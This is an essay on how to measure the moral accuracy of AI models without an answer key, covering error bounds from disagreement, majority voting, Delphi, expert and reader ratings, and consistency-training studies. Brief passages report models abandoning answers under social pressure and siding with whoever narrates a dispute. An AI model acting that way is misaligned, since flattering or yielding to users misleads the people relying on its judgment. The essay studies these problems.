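Suppose a hospital asks a model about 100 seriously ill patients, and continuing treatment is right for 70 of them. For each patient, the model answers "no" to both "Should we continue treatment?" and "Should we stop treatment?" The table shows the average error across all the patients, counting each wrong decision as 1.

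| How staff ask | What happens | Bias² | Noise² | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either question, at random | Half continue, by luck | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Always "Should we continue?" | Everyone stops | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Always "Should we stop?" | Everyone continues | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |

Either standard question removes all the noise, but one makes the decisions worse and the other makes them better. Whoever designed the form may not have known that the choice mattered. If the hospital asks both questions, it will see that the answers conflict and can leave the decision to a doctor.

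A standard question wouldn't remove all the noise, because two nurses may describe the same patient differently. A checklist like the Apgar score limits the effect of such differences by accepting only a few numbers, but a language model reads the whole description, including its tone and point of view.

Asking both questions also won't reveal a bias that stays the same under every wording. Cheung and colleagues found that models usually favored inaction over action in moral dilemmas, and more strongly than people did. This is called omission bias, and a model that has it could refuse to sacrifice one person for five however someone phrases the question. Averaging repeated answers wouldn't remove the bias either, since the answers would share it. But whether this preference is an error depends on whether causing a death is worse than allowing one, which people disagree about.

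## How to measure moral accuracy without an answer key

No record shows which patient deserved a kidney or how long a robber's sentence should have been. Without such an answer key, nobody can count a judge's moral mistakes directly, but we can still prove that some exist.

Suppose two judges decide the same 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether each of 100 offenders deserves prison, and they give different answers to 18 of them. If every question has one right answer, exactly one judge is wrong about each of those 18. Together they have made at least 18 mistakes in 200 decisions, so their average error rate is at least 9%, even if we never find out who was wrong about what. In general,

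average error rate ≥ share of cases on which the two judges disagree ÷ 2

The judges' error rate could be far higher than 9%. If they are both wrong about the 82 offenders they agree on, they made 182 mistakes in total, an error rate of 91%. If they had agreed on all 100 cases, their error rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Inconsistent judgments must include some errors, but judges can also be consistent and wrong.

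The same reasoning works for larger groups. In the kidney case described at the start, 47.1% of the answers favored the less popular patient. If one patient had the better claim, at least that share of the answers was wrong. A rule that always picks Patient A is either always right or always wrong. Similarly, one person who answers repeatedly and picks Patient A 86% of the time must be wrong at least 14% of the time.

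### If there is no single right answer

All of this assumes that each question has one right answer. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) points out that anyone who scores an AI model's moral answers is assuming that moral facts exist and that we can know them. Moral realists believe in such facts. Non-cognitivists think a moral claim is more like an exclamation, which is neither true nor false. Error theorists think moral claims are meant to state facts but are all false, because there are no moral facts. The paper concludes that if realism is false, nobody can benchmark ethics, because there is nothing to compare a model's answers with.

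That conclusion seems too strong, because some inconsistencies are a problem on almost any view.

| View of moral questions | If two judges disagree | If one judge contradicts herself |
|---|---|---|
| There is one right answer | One of them is wrong | One of her answers is wrong |
| The right answer depends on each person's values | Perhaps neither is wrong | One of her answers is wrong by her own standards |
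| Several answers are acceptable | Perhaps neither is wrong | Perhaps neither answer is wrong, but she treats similar people differently |
| Moral claims are neither true nor false | Neither has a fact wrong | Her attitudes conflict, and she can't act on both |

Each of these views may also be true of some questions but not others. If either answer is acceptable for 10 of the 18 offenders the judges disagree about, perhaps because the options are on a par, only the other 8 disagreements must involve a mistake. The minimum error rate then falls from 9% to 4%.

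Researchers can also measure how easily a model's moral judgments change, which doesn't require knowing the moral truth. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) tests whether social pressure moves AI models toward or away from the labels in ETHICS, a widely used set of moral questions. The paper uses those labels as a working reference, not as objective truth. A model that abandons its answer whenever someone pushes back has a problem even if some of the labels are wrong.

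### Asking again

The simplest substitute for an answer key is to repeat the question and compare the answers. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* describes consistency as a minimum requirement, since an adviser who gives different advice on the same issue isn't reliable. Repeating a question takes little effort and can expose mistakes that nobody would notice in a single answer.

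*Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports how two models replied when each was asked 1,000 times whether to pull a lever that would divert a trolley. GPT-4o answered yes in 41.5% of its replies and no in 30.7%, and mostly hedged in the rest, while o1-mini answered yes in 99.2%. If there is a right answer, at least 30.7% of GPT-4o's replies were wrong, but o1-mini's were either almost all right or almost all wrong.

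The order reversed when the models were asked whether to push a man off a footbridge, with GPT-4o more consistent than o1-mini. GPT-4o's answer was no 89% of the time and never yes, while 40.1% of o1-mini's replies were yes, 19.4% were no and about a third were refusals. A researcher who used repeatability to choose the better moral adviser would therefore pick a different model for each dilemma.

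### Comparing verdicts with principles

A person can give the same answer to the same case every time and still contradict their own principles. If a judge believes race should never affect a sentence but gives longer sentences to Black defendants than to other defendants with the same records, either the principle or some of the sentences must be wrong. Checking for such conflicts tests consistency across different cases, not just repeated ones.

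The goal is usually reflective equilibrium, a fit between principles and verdicts. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) explains how the philosopher John Rawls developed the idea. In 1951 he proposed looking for patterns in the moral opinions of many different people. Twenty years later he added that a theory of justice could sometimes overrule a belief that most people held.

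Coherence is more demanding than repeatability, but someone can achieve it by changing the wrong belief. The judge could remove the conflict by deciding that race does matter. A slave owner who thought that some people were born to serve others may have had few conflicts to resolve. Two thoughtful people who start from different convictions may also reach different views that are each coherent, and if there is one right answer, at least one of them is wrong.

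### Counting votes

Another option is to ask many people and take the majority's answer. The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that if every voter is right more than half the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is more likely to be right than a single voter. Under the same conditions, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right.

Suppose three voters are each right 60% of the time. The chance that all three are right is 0.6³, or 0.216. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.432. The majority is therefore right about 65% of the time. The table shows how this figure changes in larger groups and when Condorcet's assumptions fail.

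| Number of voters | Each right 60% of the time, independently | Each right 40% of the time, independently | Each right 60% of the time, with a shared prejudice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | 66% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% | 70% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 70% |

If voters are usually wrong, adding more of them makes the majority less accurate. The last column shows what happens if a prejudice makes every voter wrong in 30% of cases and each voter is right about 86% of the time in the rest. Each of these voters is as accurate overall as those in the first column, but their majority can't be right more than 70% of the time, however many vote.

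Unanimous verdicts, which look the most trustworthy, would include every case in which a shared prejudice misled the whole group. Polling more people who held an old consensus about slavery or the rights of wives couldn't have shown whether it was correct.

Asking a language model the same question 101 times has a similar weakness, since the runs share the same training. Using 101 different models would help less than it seems, because they also tend to make the same mistakes.

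Majority votes can contradict each other even when every voter is consistent. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit studied this problem, and Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar raise it in *Beyond Verdicts* as an objection to treating pooled opinions as the truth. Suppose an ethics committee should approve a study if and only if it is safe and the participants consent freely.

| Committee member | Is it safe? | Is consent free? | Approve the study? |
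|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's three answers are consistent, but a majority thinks the study meets the first condition, a majority thinks it meets the second, and a majority votes to reject it. At least one of these three majority verdicts must be wrong. An AI system that learned the majority's answer to each question separately would learn the contradiction.

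### Delphi and the crowd

Jiang and colleagues built an AI system, Delphi, that learned from the crowd in this way. They trained it on 1.7 million judgments about everyday situations. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) points out that all five sources of these judgments used crowdsourcing. Delphi could respond to small changes in a description. It judged that killing a bear was wrong, killing one to save a child was okay, and killing one to please a child was wrong.

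On examples it hadn't seen, Delphi gave the crowd's answer 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a leading language model of the time. This is impressive as a prediction of what people will say, but Delphi's moral accuracy also depends on how often the crowd was right. Suppose the crowd answered 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and Delphi disagreed with it on 7.2% of them. Delphi would be right 97.2% of the time if every disagreement corrected a mistake by the crowd, and 82.8% of the time if every disagreement was a new mistake. If the crowd was right only half the time, Delphi would be right at most 57.2% of the time.

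*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) compares this with a system that perfectly predicts how people answer math questions. It would reproduce common mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller, and nobody would call it good at math. The comparison is fair, but in math we can identify the mistakes with proofs. With Delphi, a critic who says the crowd was wrong needs some other reason for thinking so.

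*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) criticizes the project more broadly, arguing that averaging individual moral judgments produces contradictions and that ethical inquiry is a social achievement, not a test that a machine can pass. It also warns researchers not to assume that future technology must rely on automated moral judgments.

Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as a description of people's moral judgments, and they report that it has pervasive biases and inconsistencies. In Rawls's terms, Delphi collects moral opinions without correcting them. It therefore couldn't tell a widely shared insight from a widely shared prejudice. To do that, a system would need some source of moral knowledge besides popular opinion.

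### Learning from annotators who disagree

A simple majority vote counts a careless person's label as much as a careful person's. *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) instead used a statistical method that gives more weight to people who seem more reliable. It applied the method to more than 250,000 labels that almost 700 people had given to over 100,000 tweets, Reddit comments and news excerpts. The labels recorded whether a text expressed a moral theme such as care, fairness or loyalty.

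Suppose one annotator finds the theme of care in a text and two others don't. The first is right 90% of the time, and the other two are each right 60% of the time. Before reading the text, we thought it equally likely that the theme was there or not, which is odds of 1 to 1. Each label then changes the odds:

odds that the theme is there = 1 × (0.9 ÷ 0.1) × (0.4 ÷ 0.6) × (0.4 ÷ 0.6) = 4

Odds of 4 to 1 are a probability of 80%, so the method favors the one reliable annotator's answer over the majority's. It also records a 20% chance that she is wrong, whereas a majority vote would have recorded only "no".

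Skorski and Landowska didn't know how reliable each annotator was, so their software estimated the annotators' reliability and the true labels together, searching for a combination that made the answers the annotators gave likely. This method rates annotators as reliable if they usually agree with other reliable annotators.

But two explanations fit such data equally well: most annotators are usually right, or they are usually wrong and every true label is the reverse of what it seems. Skorski and Landowska assume, much as Condorcet did, that people are right more often than wrong. Their method also treats annotators' mistakes as independent once the true label is fixed, so people who share a blind spot will look reliable because they agree. It can discount careless annotators, but it can't detect a mistake that nearly everyone makes.

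Skorski and Landowska then added three language models, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, as extra annotators. The models typically ranked in the top 25%. When a theme was present, the models missed it 19.4% of the time on average, compared with 52.7% for people. They were more likely than people to report a theme that was absent, with average rates of 16.1% and 10.1%. An independent expert reviewed a selection of posts in which the models had found much more moral content than people had, and agreed with the models about most of them.

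Whether the models or people made fewer mistakes depends on how common the themes are. If half of the texts contain a given theme, these averages imply that the models are wrong about 18% of the time and people about 31%. If only a tenth do, the models are wrong about 16% of the time and people about 14%. Kozminski University's *Does AI have a "better conscience" than we do?* treats misses as the more dangerous mistake, which favors the models. That may be right for a company looking for threats of violence, but it is less right for one that deletes whatever its software flags.

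The task was also easier to define than most moral questions. The post "Marriage is sacred and should be protected from secular corruption" clearly expresses the theme of sanctity, and people can agree that it does even if they disagree with the post. A model that recognizes moral themes well may still be bad at deciding what people should do.

### Asking experts

If ordinary people share too many mistakes, agreement with experts might be a better measure. Engineers test medical software against specialists' diagnoses, and an early program called MedEthEx took a similar approach to medical ethics. A professional ethicist worked through cases such as a patient refusing treatment. For each case, she scored how strongly four duties applied (respecting the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and being just) and said which response was right. The program then derived a rule that fit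 all her answers.

MedEthEx needed one definite answer for each case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* points out that ethicists disagree about cases, general principles and whole theories. A program like this can therefore accurately copy one expert, but choosing which expert to copy is part of the moral question. Experts who agree may have studied with the same teachers, which would make their agreement weaker evidence that they are right.

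We can tell whether a doctor is an expert by checking her patients' health. It is harder to say what would show that someone is a moral expert. The order in which trolley cases are presented affects philosophers' verdicts as much as other people's. Kilov and colleagues asked philosophers and lay people to analyze 12 everyday moral problems, and almost 600 people then compared the answers without knowing who had written them. They rated the philosophers no better than the lay people at picking out what mattered, weighing it or reaching a conclusion.

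This is weak evidence against moral expertise. The researchers used answers from only nine philosophers, and they chose the best of several lay answers to each problem. The raters weren't experts either, so they may not have recognized better reasoning.

### Preferring the machine's advice

Readers' ratings are also the main evidence that AI gives good moral advice. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 286 American adults compared pairs of explanations of why ten actions were or weren't wrong. GPT-4 wrote one explanation in each pair and a philosophy undergraduate wrote the other, but the readers didn't know that a computer was involved. They rated GPT-4's explanations higher on almost every quality, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness.

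A stronger test compared GPT-4 with Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes The Ethicist, an advice column in the New York Times. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, used 20 dilemmas that the column had published after the model's release, so GPT-4 couldn't have memorized Appiah's replies. They also gave GPT-4 an example of his writing to make the styles similar. Readers who saw both pieces of advice without names preferred GPT-4's in 57% of cases. Other readers, who rated single pieces of advice, rated the two sources about equally.

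The readers included academics and clergy with experience in ethics. They chose GPT-4's advice 55.5% of the time, but only 11 took part in that comparison, so the result could easily be due to chance.

These studies show that people find the advice useful and well argued. But well-argued advice can still be wrong, since two columnists can make excellent cases for opposite conclusions. Aharoni and colleagues warn that people may accept harmful advice because it sounds good. A reply to their study, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the high ratings to style.

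Ratings also depend on who people think wrote the advice, which can't affect whether it is correct. In a further experiment by Meincke and colleagues, 53.2% of choices favored the human expert when labels showed who had written what, compared with 46.3% without labels. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) found a similar effect in *A moral Turing test*, which used answers from older GPT-3.5 models. In difficult dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a footbridge, people agreed with AI answers more often than with human ones. But they were less likely to agree with an answer if they believed an AI had written it, whether or not one had.

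### Better conditions

Researchers can look for better conditions for judgment instead of better judges. If a surgeon changes her choice of patient after sleeping and reading the patients' charts, most people would trust the second choice.

The evidence is more persuasive when people who disagreed come to agree. Suppose 40% of judges want to jail a defendant before they read his full file, and 10% do afterwards. If there is one right answer, at least 40% of the first verdicts were wrong, but perhaps only 10% of the second ones were. This doesn't prove that the judges improved, because a misleading document in the file could have moved them toward the wrong answer.

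It can also be hard to say which conditions are better for moral judgment. Discussion seems mainly to have led mock jurors to award higher punitive damages, even though it sounds helpful. Some people think a judge sees a case more clearly after meeting the defendant, while others think sympathy will cloud her judgment. Deciding whether she should meet the defendant requires a view about whether sympathy reveals something morally important, which is often what the two sides disagree about.

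### Later opinion

The last substitute is to wait, then score old judgments against current ones to see which methods did well. This works if we assume that moral opinion has improved. For example, many people once defended slavery, and almost nobody does now. Kant's principle against treating people merely as means would score better than his view of marriage. The 100-to-1 rule for crack and powder cocaine would score badly, because Congress later abandoned it.

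Unlike counting votes at the time, this test can catch mistakes that everyone once shared. Researchers could also use it on AI by training a language model only on texts from before 1850, applying some method for improving its moral reasoning, and checking whether its views moved toward those people later adopted.

But we use our current opinions to judge whether opinion has improved, so we have to assume that we are right where we disagree with our ancestors. Changes in moral opinion can also reverse. A model could pass the test by predicting which way opinion would move, much as Delphi predicted what the crowd would say. And the test works only for questions that people have since settled, which may be easier than those that still divide them. It can't check a model's answer to a question a hospital faces now, such as which patient should get a kidney.

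### What moral benchmarks test

Most tests of AI models' moral judgment rely on one of these substitutes. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 such evaluations from 2020 to 2025. Fifty-two of them (75%) scored models against a reference standard, such as the answers of crowd workers or experts. Twenty-eight tested whether a model's answers were consistent, and ten tested whether they were reasonable.

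Researchers do not agree on what the reference should be. According to *Position* (2026), each benchmark uses its own collection of moral norms, so two tests of the same moral theory may represent it differently. A model could do well on one and badly on the other without changing its reasoning. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024), in *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, question whether moral theories belong in these tests. Philosophers designed the theories to organize moral considerations, not to measure how anyone reasons, and someone who knows them well may still behave badly.

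The questions are a problem too. Snoswell and colleagues found that nearly all the evaluations described a situation in a few sentences, with little beyond the morally relevant details. They compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and testing it on the last 1%. Only three evaluations checked whether a model could tell that it needed more information.

Kilov and colleagues tested six models on 12 cases from earlier research, and all six did at least as well as lay people. They then wrote 12 new cases that hid the important facts among irrelevant ones. On these, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek's chat model did worse than lay people at picking out the important facts, and none of the six did better. The new cases also couldn't have appeared in the models' training data, which may explain part of the change. These models are no longer current, but the result suggests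 that a high score on short dilemmas may not carry over to a real case file.

For most hard questions, Snoswell and colleagues would judge a model by whether it is reasonable, not by whether it finds a single right answer. A reasonable model would give verdicts within an acceptable range, support them with adequate reasons, treat similar cases alike and make only understandable mistakes.

This is a sensible way to use the moral knowledge we have, because people often agree on what is clearly wrong even when they disagree about what is best. But someone still has to set the limits of the acceptable range, and a range most people endorsed in 1850 would have included verdicts we now find appalling.

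### Training a model to be decisive

Two experiments in 2026 made models more consistent in one respect and checked whether their judgments improved. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (October 2026), De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet trained a small Gemma model on 156 dilemmas from four classic novels. Each dilemma involved two duties, and software had checked that nobody could fulfil both. The model wrote eight arguments about a dilemma at a time, compared them in pairs and received a reward for the ones it judged best. The researchers hoped that a model that argued better would also judge better.

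| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict flips when the options change places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with the narrator, whoever is telling the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

After training, the model changed its answers much less often when the options were reordered. If the dilemmas had right answers, these changes imply an average error rate of at least 7% before training and at least about 3% afterwards. But a lower minimum doesn't mean fewer mistakes, and on the fables, which come with an accepted moral, the model made slightly more mistakes after training.

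Siding with the narrator is a kind of inconsistency, because a model that hears both sides of a dispute and tells each person they did nothing wrong is often contradicting itself. The training hardly affected this tendency, so a model can become more consistent in one way without becoming more consistent in another. The improvement didn't even extend to other tasks that involved order. When the trained model compared other people's arguments, its verdict changed with their order in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training.

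De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained only one size of model, and each version only once, though the same pattern appeared in two variations of the training. They rewarded the model for arguing well, not for consistency itself. Directly rewarding it for giving the same verdict from both sides of a quarrel might make it more consistent.

### Keeping to one moral theory

*Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, March 2026) tested consistency of principle. Six OpenAI models, including GPT-5 and GPT-4o, judged 100 scenarios from three benchmarks. In some runs the models could use any moral reasoning, and in others they had to keep to one of five moral theories, such as utilitarianism or Kant's ethics. They answered either freely or in a fixed series of steps. The table shows how often their judgments matched the benchmarks' labels.

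| | Any mix of theories | One theory only |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in steps | 60.8% | 53.4% |
| Free answer | 53.8% | 54.0% |

Keeping to one theory lowered the models' scores by about 7 points when they reasoned in steps, and made no real difference when they didn't. Reasoning in steps helped only when they could draw on several theories. Dancy and other particularists might expect this, since they think no short list of principles covers every case.

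In a larger test that let GPT-5 and two open models choose freely among theories, a single theory dominated all four steps in only about 17% of answers. Those answers were slightly more accurate than the ones that switched theories at every step (63.8% versus 61.8%). The difference was larger for GPT-5 and reversed for Llama 3.3. A model may keep to one theory when a case is easy, which would make consistent answers more accurate even if consistency didn't help. The experiment in which the researchers imposed a theory is better evidence of whether consistency improves accuracy.

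But "accuracy" here means agreement with labels that mostly reflect ordinary moral opinion, which itself draws on several theories. A strict utilitarian would expect to lose points on such a test and would say some of the labels are wrong. The 53.4% is also an average over five theories that contradict one another, so it would be low even if one theory were true and the models had applied that theory perfectly.
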